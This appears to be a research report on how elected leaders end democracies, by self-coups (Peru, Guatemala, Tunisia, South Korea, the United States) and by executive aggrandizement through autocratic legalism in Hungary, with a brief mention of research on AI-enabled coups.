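# Self-coups and executive aggrandizement as routes to autocracy

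## The ways a democracy can end

Self-coups and executive aggrandizement, together called incumbent takeovers, are two ways an elected leader can end a democracy from within. A self-coup (*autogolpe* in Spanish) is a sudden, illegal move by a sitting leader to disable other institutions or to stay in office, as when President Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's congress in 1992. Executive aggrandizement is slower and looks lawful. The leader uses votes, laws and decrees to weaken the courts, the legislature, the press and other checks on executive power one at a time.

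*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) notes that for most of the twentieth century, research on how democracies fail concentrated on military coups. Researchers have since shifted their attention to incumbents. The newer literature uses several terms for the same thing, and a few terms whose meaning varies by writer.

### What counts as a democracy

The political scientist Adam Przeworski gives the simplest definition of democracy. His *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* calls a regime democratic if and only if "people are free to choose, including to remove, governments". His separate defence of the idea, *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, takes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter the view of democracy as a system in which competitive elections select the rulers. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that such a system is desirable because it lets citizens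 get rid of governments without bloodshed. The definition does not require good government or a fair distribution of wealth. The test for any leader accused of ending a democracy is therefore whether voters could still remove that leader.

The test is hard to apply because an election can take place on schedule and still give voters no real chance. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which scores countries with the help of several thousand experts, uses more criteria. Its annual survey, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), defines an electoral democracy by free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage, elected officials who hold power in practice as well as on paper, parties that can form and compete freely, and a reasonably level field in speech, media and civil society.

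A liberal democracy meets those conditions and also limits what the winner of an election may do. The legislature and the judiciary constrain the executive, and the rule of law protects everyone's civil liberties equally. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index combines the electoral conditions and these limits in a score from 0 to 1. Nord and colleagues counted 31 liberal democracies at the end of 2025 (down from 45 in 2009), 56 electoral democracies and 92 autocracies.

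Checks on the executive are the courts, legislature, auditors, press and elections that can stop or remove a head of government. Grillo and colleagues divide them into vertical checks, which come from voters and other large groups of citizens, and horizontal checks, which come from other members of the elite, such as another branch of government, party leaders or media outlets.

A leader can escape some of these checks and still be subject to others, a distinction that Grillo and colleagues formalize in the model they use to compare existing theories. An incumbent can initially choose any policy between −z and z, where z is the amount of discretion that institutions allow. The incumbent then attempts a subversion of democracy of size ρ. A "restrainer", such as a court or the opposition, can fight the attempt at a cost c, in which case it fails with probability q. A successful attempt can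 widen the range of available policies to between −(z + ρ) and z + ρ, which Grillo and colleagues call aggrandizement. It can also raise φ, the probability that the incumbent stays in office after voters have withdrawn their support, which they call electoral manipulation. If φ reached 1, the incumbent would be fully entrenched, because no election could remove them.

### Backsliding and breakdown

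Much of the vocabulary for incumbent takeovers comes from the political scientist Nancy Bermeo's article *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). It defines backsliding as the state-led weakening or removal of any institution on which an existing democracy depends. The definition is broad enough to include both a general who dissolves parliament and a president who rewrites the libel laws, and it covers damage that stops well short of dictatorship.

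Democratic breakdown is narrower than backsliding and occurs when a country stops meeting a stated minimum standard of democracy. In V-Dem's scheme, backsliding becomes breakdown when the country becomes an autocracy. By the scores for 2025, the United States had backslid but not broken down. Nord and colleagues describe the decline as the most dramatic in the country's history and reclassify the country from a liberal to an electoral democracy, but find its elections largely unaffected so far. By the same scores, Hungary had become an electoral autocracy, a regime that holds multiparty elections without the freedoms that would make them fair. Many scholars use a related term, competitive authoritarianism, for regimes whose elections are real but so tilted that the incumbent rarely loses.

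Which countries count as democracies depends partly on measurement. Nord and colleagues' best estimate is 87 democracies in 2025, but allowing for error in the countries near the threshold, the number could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Change is harder to measure, because datasets match fairly well on which countries are democratic but poorly on which have become less so. *Unwelcome Change* (Waldner and Lust 2018) reports that measures of regime type correlate at about 0.85, while the average correlation between any two of five datasets that can register movement towards or away from democracy is only 0.33.

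Waldner and Lust define backsliding more narrowly than Bermeo. They limit it to a series of incremental steps and require losses in at least two of three areas: competition, participation and accountability. A military coup therefore counts as backsliding for Bermeo but not for Waldner and Lust, because it is a single decisive act. Bermeo's broader definition has the practical advantage of covering attacks on democracy by both generals and presidents.

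### Who acts, how fast, and under what law

The ways a democracy can end differ in who acts, how quickly the change comes, and whether the people responsible follow legal procedures.

| Route | Who acts | Speed | Forms of law | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military coup | Soldiers or other state elites, against the executive | Hours or days | Broken | Thailand, May 2014: the army took power and made no promise of elections |
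| Promissory coup | Soldiers or other state elites, in the name of democracy | Hours or days | Broken, with a promise to restore them | Honduras, 2009: an election followed five months after the coup |
| Self-coup | The incumbent | Hours or days | Broken | Peru, 1992: Fujimori shut congress |
| Executive aggrandizement | The incumbent, usually with a legislative majority | Years | Kept, at least on the surface | Ecuador, 2007 to 2015: Rafael Correa rebuilt the institutions by referendum and statute |
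| Strategic election manipulation | The incumbent | Months or years before the vote | Mostly kept | Venezuela, by 2016: the electoral commission heavily favoured the government |

Some democracies end in ways that fit none of these rows. A foreign army can end a democracy, as Germany's did in the Netherlands in 1940. Svolik (2019), in *Polarization versus Democracy*, also sets apart cases in which civil conflict or political instability weakened the state itself and no particular person or group took power.

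Bermeo defines military coups as illegal attempts by soldiers or other state elites to oust a sitting executive. In a self-coup or executive aggrandizement, the executive stays in office while the institutions around them change.

In a promissory coup, the leaders claim to be defending democratic legality and publicly promise early elections. Most successful coups since 1990 have been promissory. These promises are unreliable. Bermeo followed the twelve promissory coups that succeeded in democracies between 1990 and 2012 and found that elections took more than six years in Gambia, Pakistan and Fiji. In Haiti the military never held them, and the elected president returned only after a foreign intervention. Coup leaders or their favoured candidates won half of the post-coup elections that Western observers rated acceptable. Bermeo recorded a substantial improvement in political and civil rights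 only in Lesotho.

Bermeo defines a self-coup narrowly, as a freely elected chief executive suspending the constitution outright to gather power all at once. The defining feature of executive aggrandizement is that every change goes through legal channels, either by a vote or by the lawful decree of someone who won a free election, so the leader can present it as the will of the people.

In 2007 President Rafael Correa of Ecuador asked voters whether to elect an assembly to write a new constitution, and 82 percent said yes. The assembly then forced the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its lawmaking. Fujimori had also shut down a legislature in Peru, but Correa did so after a referendum. In 2008, 64 percent of voters approved the new constitution. Correa's side changed the rules for licensing parties, drawing districts and allocating seats, and in 2013 his party won 73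 percent of the seats in the legislature, while its nearest rival won less than 9 percent. The constitution allowed amendments by a two-thirds majority, and in December 2015 the legislature used an amendment to abolish presidential term limits. Correa had defensive reasons to want more power, since each of the three previous elected presidents had lost office early. He also benefited from the economy, as poverty and inequality were falling at a rate the country had not seen before.

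It can be very hard to tell, while a democracy is backsliding, whether it will break down. At the end of 2015, Bermeo cited Correa's recent announcement that he would not run again in Ecuador and the Venezuelan opposition's new legislative supermajority as signs that backsliding could be reversed. Ten years later, V-Dem classified Ecuador as an electoral democracy and Venezuela as an electoral autocracy.

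Strategic election manipulation often accompanies aggrandizement. It covers any tactic that gives the incumbent an unfair advantage without making the election look fraudulent, such as keeping opponents off the air or off the ballot, packing the electoral commission, spending public money on the campaign, or changing the electoral rules. Nearly all of it happens long before polling day. Bermeo contrasts it with a sixth variety of backsliding, blatant election-day fraud, which has become rarer, and quotes a diplomat's remark that "only amateurs steal elections on election-day". The boundary between strategic manipulation and aggrandizement is not sharp, and Correa's new rules on districts and seats count as both.

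Speed is a less reliable way to tell a self-coup from executive aggrandizement than the table implies. Since 2000, only six one-year falls in the Liberal Democracy Index have been larger than that of the United States in 2025. Five came from military coups, including two in Thailand (2006 and 2014), and one came from a self-coup in Tunisia, which V-Dem dates to 2022. Other countries that have moved towards autocracy in recent decades typically took about ten years to fall as far as the United States did in one. Nord and colleagues nonetheless classify the American case as executive aggrandizement, the most rapid in modern history. This is consistent with Bermeo's definition if aggrandizement is defined by its legal form and is usually, but not necessarily, slow. Whether all the American measures were lawful is a separate dispute.

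### Two trends under one name

Bermeo separates executive coups, another name for self-coups, from executive aggrandizement because the two have moved in opposite directions. Bermeo lists five executive coups in the 1990s (Peru, Armenia, Belarus, Zambia and Haiti) but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Aggrandizement rose over the same period. A combined count of "incumbent takeovers" could therefore rise even while self-coups were becoming rare.

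The evidence that executive coups have declined is stronger than the evidence that aggrandizement has risen. The decline rests on a count, though it covers only six events and stops in 2013, and executive coups still happen, as in Tunisia. For the rise of aggrandizement, Bermeo gives cases, including Turkey, Ecuador, Senegal and Ukraine, but no count. Waldner and Lust also report that both military coups and self-coups have declined since 1990, but they cite Bermeo and earlier work by Svolik for this, so their agreement adds less support than it appears to.

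Other writers use these terms differently. Waldner and Lust call self-coups "executive takeovers", while Svolik uses that phrase for any subversion of democracy by an incumbent, fast or slow. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan (2025) interviewed Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought who studies how small groups might use AI to seize power. Davidson describes an "executive coup" as a head of state's drawn-out removal of checks, gives Venezuela as the best example, and agrees that "self-coup" means the same thing. In Bermeo's terms, Venezuela is a case of aggrandizement. Bermeo found that executive coups are disappearing while aggrandizement is spreading, so a reader who applied the first finding to Davidson's "executive coups" would wrongly conclude that they are becoming rarer.

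Svolik claims that since the end of the Cold War subversion by elected incumbents has become the most common form of democratic breakdown, accounting for four in every five since the 2000s. A second claim is that anyone who achieved AI-assisted entrenchment would most likely have started as an incumbent. In this kind of entrenchment, a ruler's hold on power comes about or lasts because AI systems have replaced the soldiers, officials and supporters whose cooperation the ruler would otherwise need. Davidson comes close to this second claim in the interview with Filan, arguing that mature democracies withstand military coups well and executive coups less well, and that AI makes executive coups more plausible. But Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the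 people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Military officials and AI project leaders do not hold executive office, so the claim about incumbents needs a separate argument.

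## Self-coups, from Peru in 1992 to South Korea in 2024

A self-coup is a sudden, illegal move by a sitting leader against institutions that could restrain or remove that leader. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) uses nearly the same definition in a database of 147 self-coups since 1950.

A president who has lost an election but not yet left office still counts as a sitting leader. Illegality matters because some constitutions let a president close the legislature. When Peru's President Martín Vizcarra dissolved Congress in September 2019, many of its members called it a coup. A few months later, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled by four votes to three that he had acted within the constitution.

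Goldsmith's definition is broader than Bermeo's. It includes unelected leaders, and it counts an illegal attack on another institution even if the constitution stays formally in force. Bermeo's list of executive coups in the 1990s leaves out Guatemala in 1993, where an elected president suspended the constitution and lost office a week later, so Bermeo seems to count only successful coups.

Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022) argue in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* that a self-coup also requires coercion or the threat of it. They argue that presidents need accomplices to do this, because a president personally commands no means of force and nobody has a legal duty to obey an unconstitutional order. So for any self-coup, it is useful to ask whom the leader ordered to do what, and who refused.

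### Peru, 1992

Alberto Fujimori, an agronomist with almost no party behind him, won the presidency in 1990 during hyperinflation and a war with the Maoist insurgents of the Shining Path. His party held only a small share of the seats in Congress. Pion-Berlin and colleagues point out that this made legislating difficult but not impossible, and that Fujimori was not inclined to build coalitions. In late 1991 he issued more than a hundred decrees, many on counterinsurgency, under powers that Congress had temporarily delegated to him. Congress amended or repealed several, and in early 1992 it passed a law to limit the president's use of decrees.

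On 5 April 1992 Fujimori announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, reorganizing the courts and setting up an emergency government. The 1979 constitution allowed a president to dissolve the lower house only after it had brought down three cabinets, which it had not done, and did not allow him to dissolve the Senate at all. Tanks surrounded the congressional building and soldiers kept lawmakers out. Troops also entered newsrooms, held the presidents of both chambers under house arrest and tried to seize the former president Alan García, who escaped. The heads of the armed forces publicly endorsed the move. Fujimori then dismissed thirteen Supreme Court judges and the entire constitutional tribunal.

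Members of the Congress Fujimori had closed met at Lima's bar association and swore in Vice-President Máximo San Román as the lawful president, but no ministry or military unit obeyed him. In November, a group of officers under the retired general Jaime Salinas Sedó planned to remove Fujimori and restore the constitution, but the government arrested them before they could act.

Most Peruvians approved of Fujimori's self-coup. Congress and the judges were deeply unpopular, and polls in the weeks after 5 April showed around 80 percent support for him. His position strengthened further in September, when police captured Abimael Guzmán, the founder of the Shining Path.

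Resistance from abroad had more effect than resistance at home. The United States suspended most of its aid, Venezuela suspended diplomatic relations and the Organization of American States (OAS) convened the region's foreign ministers. Fujimori had at first offered only a plebiscite, but under this pressure he promised at the ministers' meeting in the Bahamas in May to hold elections for a new congress that would also write a constitution. That satisfied most foreign governments. Several of the main opposition parties boycotted the vote in November 1992, and Fujimori's alliance won 44 of the 80 seats, which gave him a majority in the new congress.

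The new constitution replaced the two chambers with one, strengthened the presidency and permitted immediate re-election. Voters narrowly approved it in October 1993, with about 52 percent in favor. Fujimori won re-election in 1995 with about 64 percent of the vote. His majority in Congress then passed a law in 1996 that allowed him to run again, and in 1997 it dismissed three members of the new Constitutional Tribunal who had ruled against the law. By this stage Fujimori was using executive aggrandizement. He took a third term in a disputed election in 2000, but in September a television channel broadcast a video of his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, paying an opposition congressman to change sides. Fujimori flew to Japan in November and sent his resignation by fax. Congress refused it and removed him as morally unfit.

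### Guatemala, 1993

President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala copied Fujimori's plan thirteen months later. Serrano faced a corruption investigation that he feared would lead to impeachment. On 25 May 1993 he suspended much of the constitution, dissolved Congress, dismissed the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court, and ordered the electoral tribunal to call elections for an assembly to write a new constitution. He also sent police to detain the human rights ombudsman, Ramiro de León Carpio, who escaped.

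Serrano dismissed the Constitutional Court, but it kept working and that same day ruled that his decree had no legal force. The electoral tribunal refused to organize the vote. Newspapers defied the censors, and an unusual alliance of business associations, trade unions and indigenous organizations demanded a return to the constitution. The United States suspended aid and threatened to withdraw Guatemala's trade preferences, which turned many exporters against Serrano.

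The army's high command went along with Serrano at first, while other officers opposed him. After the Constitutional Court called on the security forces to carry out its ruling, the army told Serrano on 1 June that he had to leave office. His vice-president then tried to take over, but the court blocked that too. Congress chose de León Carpio, whom Serrano had tried to arrest, as president. Serrano went into exile in Panama, and Guatemala has never managed to extradite him.

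The army could have enforced Serrano's decree, and might well have done so if the business elite and foreign governments had accepted it. The court could not have removed Serrano alone, but its ruling gave officers who doubted him a lawful alternative.

### Tunisia, 2021

Kais Saied, an independent and a lecturer in constitutional law, won Tunisia's presidency by a landslide in 2019. He then shared power uneasily with a prime minister and a fragmented parliament, whose speaker was Rached Ghannouchi, the leader of the Islamist party Ennahda. On 25 July 2021, after a day of protests over the economy and the handling of Covid-19, Saied dismissed the prime minister, suspended parliament for thirty days and stripped its members of immunity.

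Saied claimed to be using Article 80 of Tunisia's 2014 constitution, which allowed exceptional measures in response to imminent danger. But the article also required parliament to remain in continuous session while such measures lasted, so it could not authorize him to close parliament. The constitution provided for a constitutional court that could have ruled on his claim, but the court did not exist because the parties had never agreed on its members.

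Saied ordered the army to close off parliament, and it obeyed. When Ghannouchi arrived in the early hours of 26 July, soldiers turned him away. The prime minister said he would hand over power to whomever the president chose. Crowds celebrated in the streets, and an early opinion poll found that nearly nine in ten Tunisians supported the measures.

Saied completed the takeover in stages. In September 2021 he set aside most of the constitution and began legislating by decree. In February 2022 he dissolved the council that oversaw the judges. In March more than half the members of parliament met online and voted to annul his measures, and he dissolved parliament the same day. In July 2022 a referendum with turnout of about 30 percent approved a new constitution that Saied had largely written himself. This sequence helps explain why V-Dem dates the self-coup to 2022. Saied won a second term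 in October 2024 with about 90 percent of the vote, after the authorities had jailed or disqualified most of his serious rivals.

### Peru again, 2022

Pedro Castillo, a rural schoolteacher and union leader, narrowly won Peru's presidency in 2021 and soon faced a hostile Congress, several criminal investigations and two failed attempts to remove him. Congress was due to debate a third removal motion on 7 December 2022. Shortly before noon that day, Castillo announced on television that he was temporarily dissolving Congress, would rule by decree until a new congress had written a constitution, and would reorganize the courts and the prosecution service. He also declared a nightly curfew.

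The speech closely followed Fujimori's, but Castillo had not secured the help he needed. Ministers resigned within minutes. The commander of the national police, Raúl Alfaro, later testified that Castillo phoned and ordered him to clear Congress and arrest the attorney general, and that he did not comply. The armed forces and the police said in a joint statement that they would not obey unconstitutional acts. The president of the Constitutional Tribunal called the speech a coup. Congress brought its session forward and removed Castillo about two hours after he had spoken, with 101 of 130 possible votes. His own police escort arrested him on the way to the Mexican embassy, and Vice-President Dina Boluarte took office. Protests by his supporters continued for weeks, and around fifty people died in the unrest, many shot by the security forces.

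In November 2025 a chamber of Peru's Supreme Court found Castillo guilty of conspiracy to commit rebellion. It rejected the more serious charge of rebellion because nobody had taken up arms. He was sentenced to 11 years, 5 months and 15 days, and another chamber has admitted his appeal, in which his lawyers seek an acquittal or the annulment of the trial (Gestión, *Admiten a trámite apelación de Pedro Castillo contra condena*, 2026). Castillo remains in prison. The government rejected his sixth pardon request in June 2026 (Yaya, *Comisión de Gracias Presidenciales rechaza indulto de Pedro Castillo*, 2026), and the courts dismissed his habeas corpus petitions that August (Vega Lavado, *Pedro Castillo seguirá preso tras el rechazo de recursos*, 2026). Two of his co-defendants, the former ministers Aníbal Torres and Willy Huerta, stay free until the appeal court confirms their sentences, and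 the court has delayed the hearing (Correo, *PJ demora apelación de caso golpe de Estado*, 2026).

### South Korea, 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol also faced an opposition-controlled legislature. Hong's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* notes that the opposition had begun 22 impeachment motions against Yoon's appointees and rejected his budget proposals. At 10:28 p.m. on 3 December 2024, Yoon declared emergency martial law on television. He put the army's chief of staff, Park An-su, in charge of enforcing it, and Park issued a decree banning political activity, including the National Assembly's.

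South Korea's constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it, so the outcome depended on whether enough lawmakers could reach the chamber. According to ICONnect, a blog on constitutional law, about 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances while some lawmakers climbed over the walls. More than 200 soldiers entered the grounds around midnight. Senior military and police officers later said Yoon had ordered them to drag lawmakers out before they could vote, according to ABC News' *South Korean court overturns impeachment of Prime Minister*, while Yoon maintained that he had sent them to keep order. At about one in the morning, 190 of the 300 members were present, including 18 from Yoon's own party, and all of them voted to end martial law. Yoon's cabinet lifted it at about 4:30.

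In South Korea, the defence minister, the army chief of staff and the head of military counterintelligence took part, but some officials in the middle of the chain of command refused. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that, after being ordered to remove lawmakers, he told reinforcements to stop before they crossed the river to the Assembly. The deputy head of the intelligence service testified that Yoon told him to help round up politicians and that he did not do so. Staff and citizens barricaded doors and stood in front of military vehicles. The Constitutional Court later found that the Assembly was able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

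The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, after a first attempt failed because most of his party boycotted the vote. On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed him by eight votes to none. *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025) lists the five grounds the court accepted: the declaration itself, the use of troops and police against the Assembly, the martial law decree, the raid on the National Election Commission, and the attempt to track former judges. Yoon argued that he had meant martial law only as a warning and that it had been too brief to do harm. The court replied that the law does not allow martial law as a warning, and that only an actual crisis beyond the capacity of the police can justify it.

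Nine criminal cases followed. *12·3 계엄 2년* (한, 2026), a Korean review of the trials two years on, covers the main one, in which a court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life imprisonment in February 2026. The judges held that he had used force to stop the Assembly from functioning. They did not impose the death penalty because he did not seem to have planned the insurrection closely and had tried to limit the use of force. The prosecutors have asked for death again on appeal, and the appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027. Yoon argues that blocking the Assembly for part of one day cannot amount to disabling it.

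Two other convictions stand for now. In July 2026 the Supreme Court made final a seven-year sentence for falsifying the martial law proclamation, denying cabinet members their right to deliberate and using the presidential guard to resist arrest (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). On 4 December 2026 an appeal court sentenced Yoon to 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones over Pyongyang two months before martial law (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026). Prosecutors said the flights were meant to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. That conviction is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that Yoon had planned little.

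Yoon's martial law was an attempted self-coup by Goldsmith's definition, and the trial court that convicted former prime minister Han Duck-soo also called it a self-coup. The Supreme Court has since sent part of Han's case back for retrial on the question of his own intent. Martial law does not meet Bermeo's definition, because Yoon abused a power that the constitution gave him and never suspended the constitution. A definition that excludes soldiers storming a parliament on a president's orders is too narrow for this report, so Goldsmith's broader one is preferable.

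### The United States, 2020 and 2021

Calling the attempt to overturn the 2020 US presidential election a self-coup is more contentious. After losing to Joe Biden, President Donald Trump pressed Justice Department officials to declare the vote irregular, urged officials in Georgia and Arizona to undo their results, and lobbied Vice-President Mike Pence to set aside electoral votes when Congress counted them on 6 January 2021. They all refused. That day Trump told a rally to march to the Capitol, and thousands of his supporters broke in and interrupted the count. Congress finished it that night.

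Pion-Berlin and colleagues argue that Trump attempted a self-coup on January 6, 2021. In their account, he tried to obstruct another branch of government to stay in office, and the crowd at the Capitol provided the coercion that the army would not. They compare him with Yahya Jammeh of Gambia, who rejected his defeat in December 2016 and declared a state of emergency. They also show that Trump had looked for military support. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had been on guard against political use of the army since June 2020, when he appeared beside Trump in a square that the authorities had just cleared of protesters.

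The first of three serious objections to the label is that Trump issued no decree and did not order state forces to stop the count. Pion-Berlin and colleagues concede that the closest he came was telling the acting defence secretary to do whatever was necessary to protect the demonstrators. The coercion came from civilians, so the argument depends on showing that Trump intended it, and part of the evidence is what he "could have anticipated" from the groups he had invited.

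Another objection concerns whether Trump's conduct was illegal. No criminal court has decided this, though courts have for Castillo and Yoon. The Senate acquitted Trump in February 2021, when 57 senators voted to convict and 67 were needed. A special counsel charged him in 2023 with conspiring to defraud the United States and to obstruct Congress, but not with insurrection. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that former presidents have broad immunity for official acts, and prosecutors dropped the case after Trump won that year's election.

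The last objection is about the meaning of "coup". Powell and Thyne (2011), whose dataset is a standard source on coups, define a coup as an attempt to unseat the chief executive. This is a reason to keep January 6 out of a list of coups, but the definition would also exclude Peru in 1992, where the president stayed in office, so it does not count against calling January 6 a self-coup.

The Cline Center at the University of Illinois, which maintains another coup dataset, at first classified the attack on the Capitol as an attempted coup by dissidents. In December 2022, after the congressional inquiry had published evidence about Trump's own part, it added the label of attempted self-coup. That seems right. The label is doubtful if it rests on the riot alone, because Trump's direct control of the crowd is hard to prove. The case for it is stronger if the pressure on state officials, the Justice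 Department and Pence counts as part of the same attempt, and stronger still for anyone who accepts the prosecutors' view that this pressure was a crime. The label does not apply under Bermeo's definition in any of these cases, since Trump did not suspend the constitution.

### What separated success from failure

| Case | Army | Legislature | Constitutional court | Leader's popularity | Result |
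|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, 1992 | Enforced the closure | Locked out; met elsewhere without effect | Dismissed | About 80 percent approval afterwards | Succeeded |
| Guatemala, 1993 | Went along, then withdrew | Closed for the week | Ruled against the president the same day | Broad opposition within days | Failed in a week |
| Tunisia, 2021 | Enforced the closure | Locked out; met online eight months later | Did not exist | Very high at first | Succeeded |
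| Peru, 2022 | Refused | Met and removed the president | Its president condemned the move | About 30 percent approval | Failed in two hours |
| South Korea, 2024 | Commanders took part; many subordinates held back | Met behind a blockade and voted | Removed the president four months later | About 20 percent approval | Failed in six hours |

Pion-Berlin and colleagues conclude that military backing separates self-coups that succeed from those that fail. Besides the United States, they examine eight countries with at least minimal democracy. Leaders succeeded in Peru, Uruguay and Pakistan, where the army supported them, and failed in Guatemala, Indonesia, Gambia and Ecuador, where it did not. El Salvador is the exception, because President Nayib Bukele had army support and still failed. In February 2020 he entered the legislature with about fifty armed soldiers and police to demand approval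 of a security loan, but backed down when the Supreme Court ruled against him. Counting each country once, all three successes were among the four leaders with army support, which would happen by chance about 7 percent of the time if that support made no difference.

The pattern suggests that military support decides whether a self-coup succeeds, but officers choose whom to support partly by guessing who will win. In Guatemala the army moved against Serrano only after the court, business and Washington had done so, and its withdrawal of support may only have completed a defeat that others had caused. Some cases are also coded generously. Gambia was a doubtful democracy because Jammeh had ruled it since his own military coup in 1994, and troops from neighbouring countries had to force him out. Military backing is also a matter of degree. In South Korea, the generals and the soldiers sent to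 the parliament acted differently. An order to clear a parliament depends on dozens of people who can delay it, though AI systems might one day reduce that dependence.

A legislature that can meet can remove the leader, as Peru's did in 2022, or cancel the measure, as South Korea's did in 2024. It also gives soldiers and officials a lawful authority to obey in place of the president. Meeting is not enough by itself, though. The Peruvian lawmakers who swore in San Román in 1992 and the Tunisian lawmakers who voted online in 2022 had the law on their side, but nobody enforced their decisions.

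Courts can help stop a self-coup if they rule quickly. Guatemala's Constitutional Court ruled within hours, while the outcome was still open. South Korea's ruled four months after martial law had ended, so its ruling punished the attempt but could not stop it. Courts are also easy targets when the public dislikes them. Voters welcomed Fujimori's and Saied's attacks on judges and legislators they considered corrupt.

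Popularity may explain more than Pion-Berlin and colleagues allow, because commanders also see the polls and the crowds. The leader's popularity relative to the institution under attack is probably what matters, but even that does not reliably predict the outcome. Only about one in ten Peruvians approved of Congress in late 2022, far fewer than approved of Castillo, yet Congress won easily. Bukele had the support of the army and overwhelming public support in 2020, but he still retreated.

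These five cases are too few to show which of these factors matters most. Peru in 1992 and Tunisia both had an obedient army, a locked-out legislature, a powerless court and a popular leader, while the three failures differed from them on nearly every count, so the effects of the factors cannot be separated. A trait that two of the five cases shared purely by chance would match the two successes one time in ten, and anyone checking a dozen such traits should expect to find about one that did. The cases also include only attempts that became public, and nobody knows how many leaders gave up after their generals refused in private.

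There is better evidence about the conditions in which self-coups begin. Pion-Berlin and colleagues cite the political scientist Gretchen Helmke, who argues that presidents are more likely to attempt one when the stakes are high and they cannot strike a deal with the legislature. All five leaders in the table lacked a dependable majority, as did Bukele in 2020, when he brought soldiers into the legislature. A year later his party won a supermajority, so he no longer needed soldiers there. On its first day, the new legislature dismissed the judges of the constitutional chamber. Their replacements let him run for a second consecutive term, which he won in 2024.

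## Executive aggrandizement and how it was done in Hungary

A leader whose party controls the legislature can often obtain by vote what Fujimori, Serrano and Yoon tried to take by force. This lawful-looking route is called executive aggrandizement. An elected executive leads it and stays in office throughout, weakening particular checks on executive power in separate steps. A vote or a decree with legal force authorizes each step.

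Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *Backsliding*, compare sixteen countries and argue that the legislature is central to the process. A president or prime minister can do a lot of damage alone, but cannot rewrite basic laws without a compliant majority. They also argue that moving in small steps helps the leader by dividing the opposition and keeping it off balance. People who would all resist the closure of a court may disagree about whether to fight a new retirement age for judges.

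Hungary under Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 2010 to 2026, is probably the most closely studied case of executive aggrandizement. It also shows that incremental change can happen quickly, since Orbán's majority passed a new constitution and more than 400 laws in under three years.

### Autocratic legalism

Researchers call the legal method autocratic legalism, a phrase the political scientist Javier Corrales coined to describe Venezuela. His *Autocratic Legalism in Venezuela* (2015) describes the use, abuse and non-use of law in the service of the executive. Use means passing laws that strengthen the executive, abuse means enforcing laws selectively against opponents, and non-use means ignoring laws that stand in the way. Kim Lane Scheppele, a sociologist and legal scholar at Princeton University, took Hungary as the main example in *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) and put more emphasis on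 new laws. In Scheppele's version, leaders treat an election victory as authority for legal changes that remove the limits on their power.

Scheppele separates legalism from constitutionalism. Legalism requires only that lawmakers follow the correct procedure, while constitutionalism also requires that the content of a law respect rights and keep power in check. A parliament that abolishes judicial review by the prescribed vote satisfies legalism but violates constitutionalism.

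Corrales identified two reasons why such laws are hard to resist. Drafters often place the clause that strengthens the executive among others that benefit citizens or political groups, who then support the whole package. And because the laws have passed through constitutional channels, opponents have few grounds to challenge them. Guatemala's Constitutional Court could void Serrano's decree within hours because the decree plainly broke the constitution, but judges cannot rule this way when parliament has changed the constitution itself.

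### The two-thirds majority

Politicians rewrote Hungary's constitution during the transition from communism in 1989 and 1990. It provided for a single-chamber parliament, which could change any constitutional provision in a single vote if two-thirds of its members agreed. The main check on the majority was a Constitutional Court that could review almost any law. Scheppele (2013), in *Not Your Father's Authoritarianism*, argues that the easy amendment rule made sense as a way to override such a powerful court, but left the system vulnerable if one party ever won two-thirds of the seats.

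By 2010 most parties other than Orbán's Fidesz had collapsed or lost their founding leaders. The Socialists had governed for eight years amid corruption scandals, and in two years the economy had gone from growing 4 percent to shrinking 5 percent. Fidesz ran in alliance with the small Christian Democratic KDNP. Observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) described a generally level playing field. The alliance won 52.7 percent of the list vote and 263 of the 386 seats. Levy (2010), in *The FIDESZ wins the 2/3 majority in the Hungarian Parliament*, noted that this was five seats more than it needed for a two-thirds majority.

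The opposition could therefore no longer block constitutional change. This happened within the rules, since Fidesz had won a fair election under an electoral system that dated from 1989.

Scheppele adds that Fidesz, during its years in opposition, hired law firms to draft the takeover laws in separate pieces, so the outside lawyers may not have understood the whole plan. The essay gives no evidence for this, but its argument about Fidesz's method does not depend on it, because the laws are public.

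### The new constitution

In 1995 parliament adopted a rule that four-fifths of its members must approve the procedure for drafting any new constitution, so that no government could write one alone. But a two-thirds majority could repeal the rule, and Fidesz did so in 2010. Parliament passed the new constitution, called the Fundamental Law, on 18 April 2011, and it took effect on 1 January 2012. Only the governing parties voted for it, and the government held no referendum.

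The opposition no longer had any say in the basic rules of politics. Changes to parliamentary procedure also often prevented its members from speaking on bills or amending them. The Fundamental Law limited the power of future majorities by assigning many subjects to "cardinal laws", which only a two-thirds majority can change. Eurozine's *Towards an illiberal democracy*, a critique of the new constitution, objects that the government could use it to lock in its own economic and social policy. *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* (Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele, 2012) concludes that Fidesz gave itself as much freedom to act as possible while entrenching its power, policies and people.

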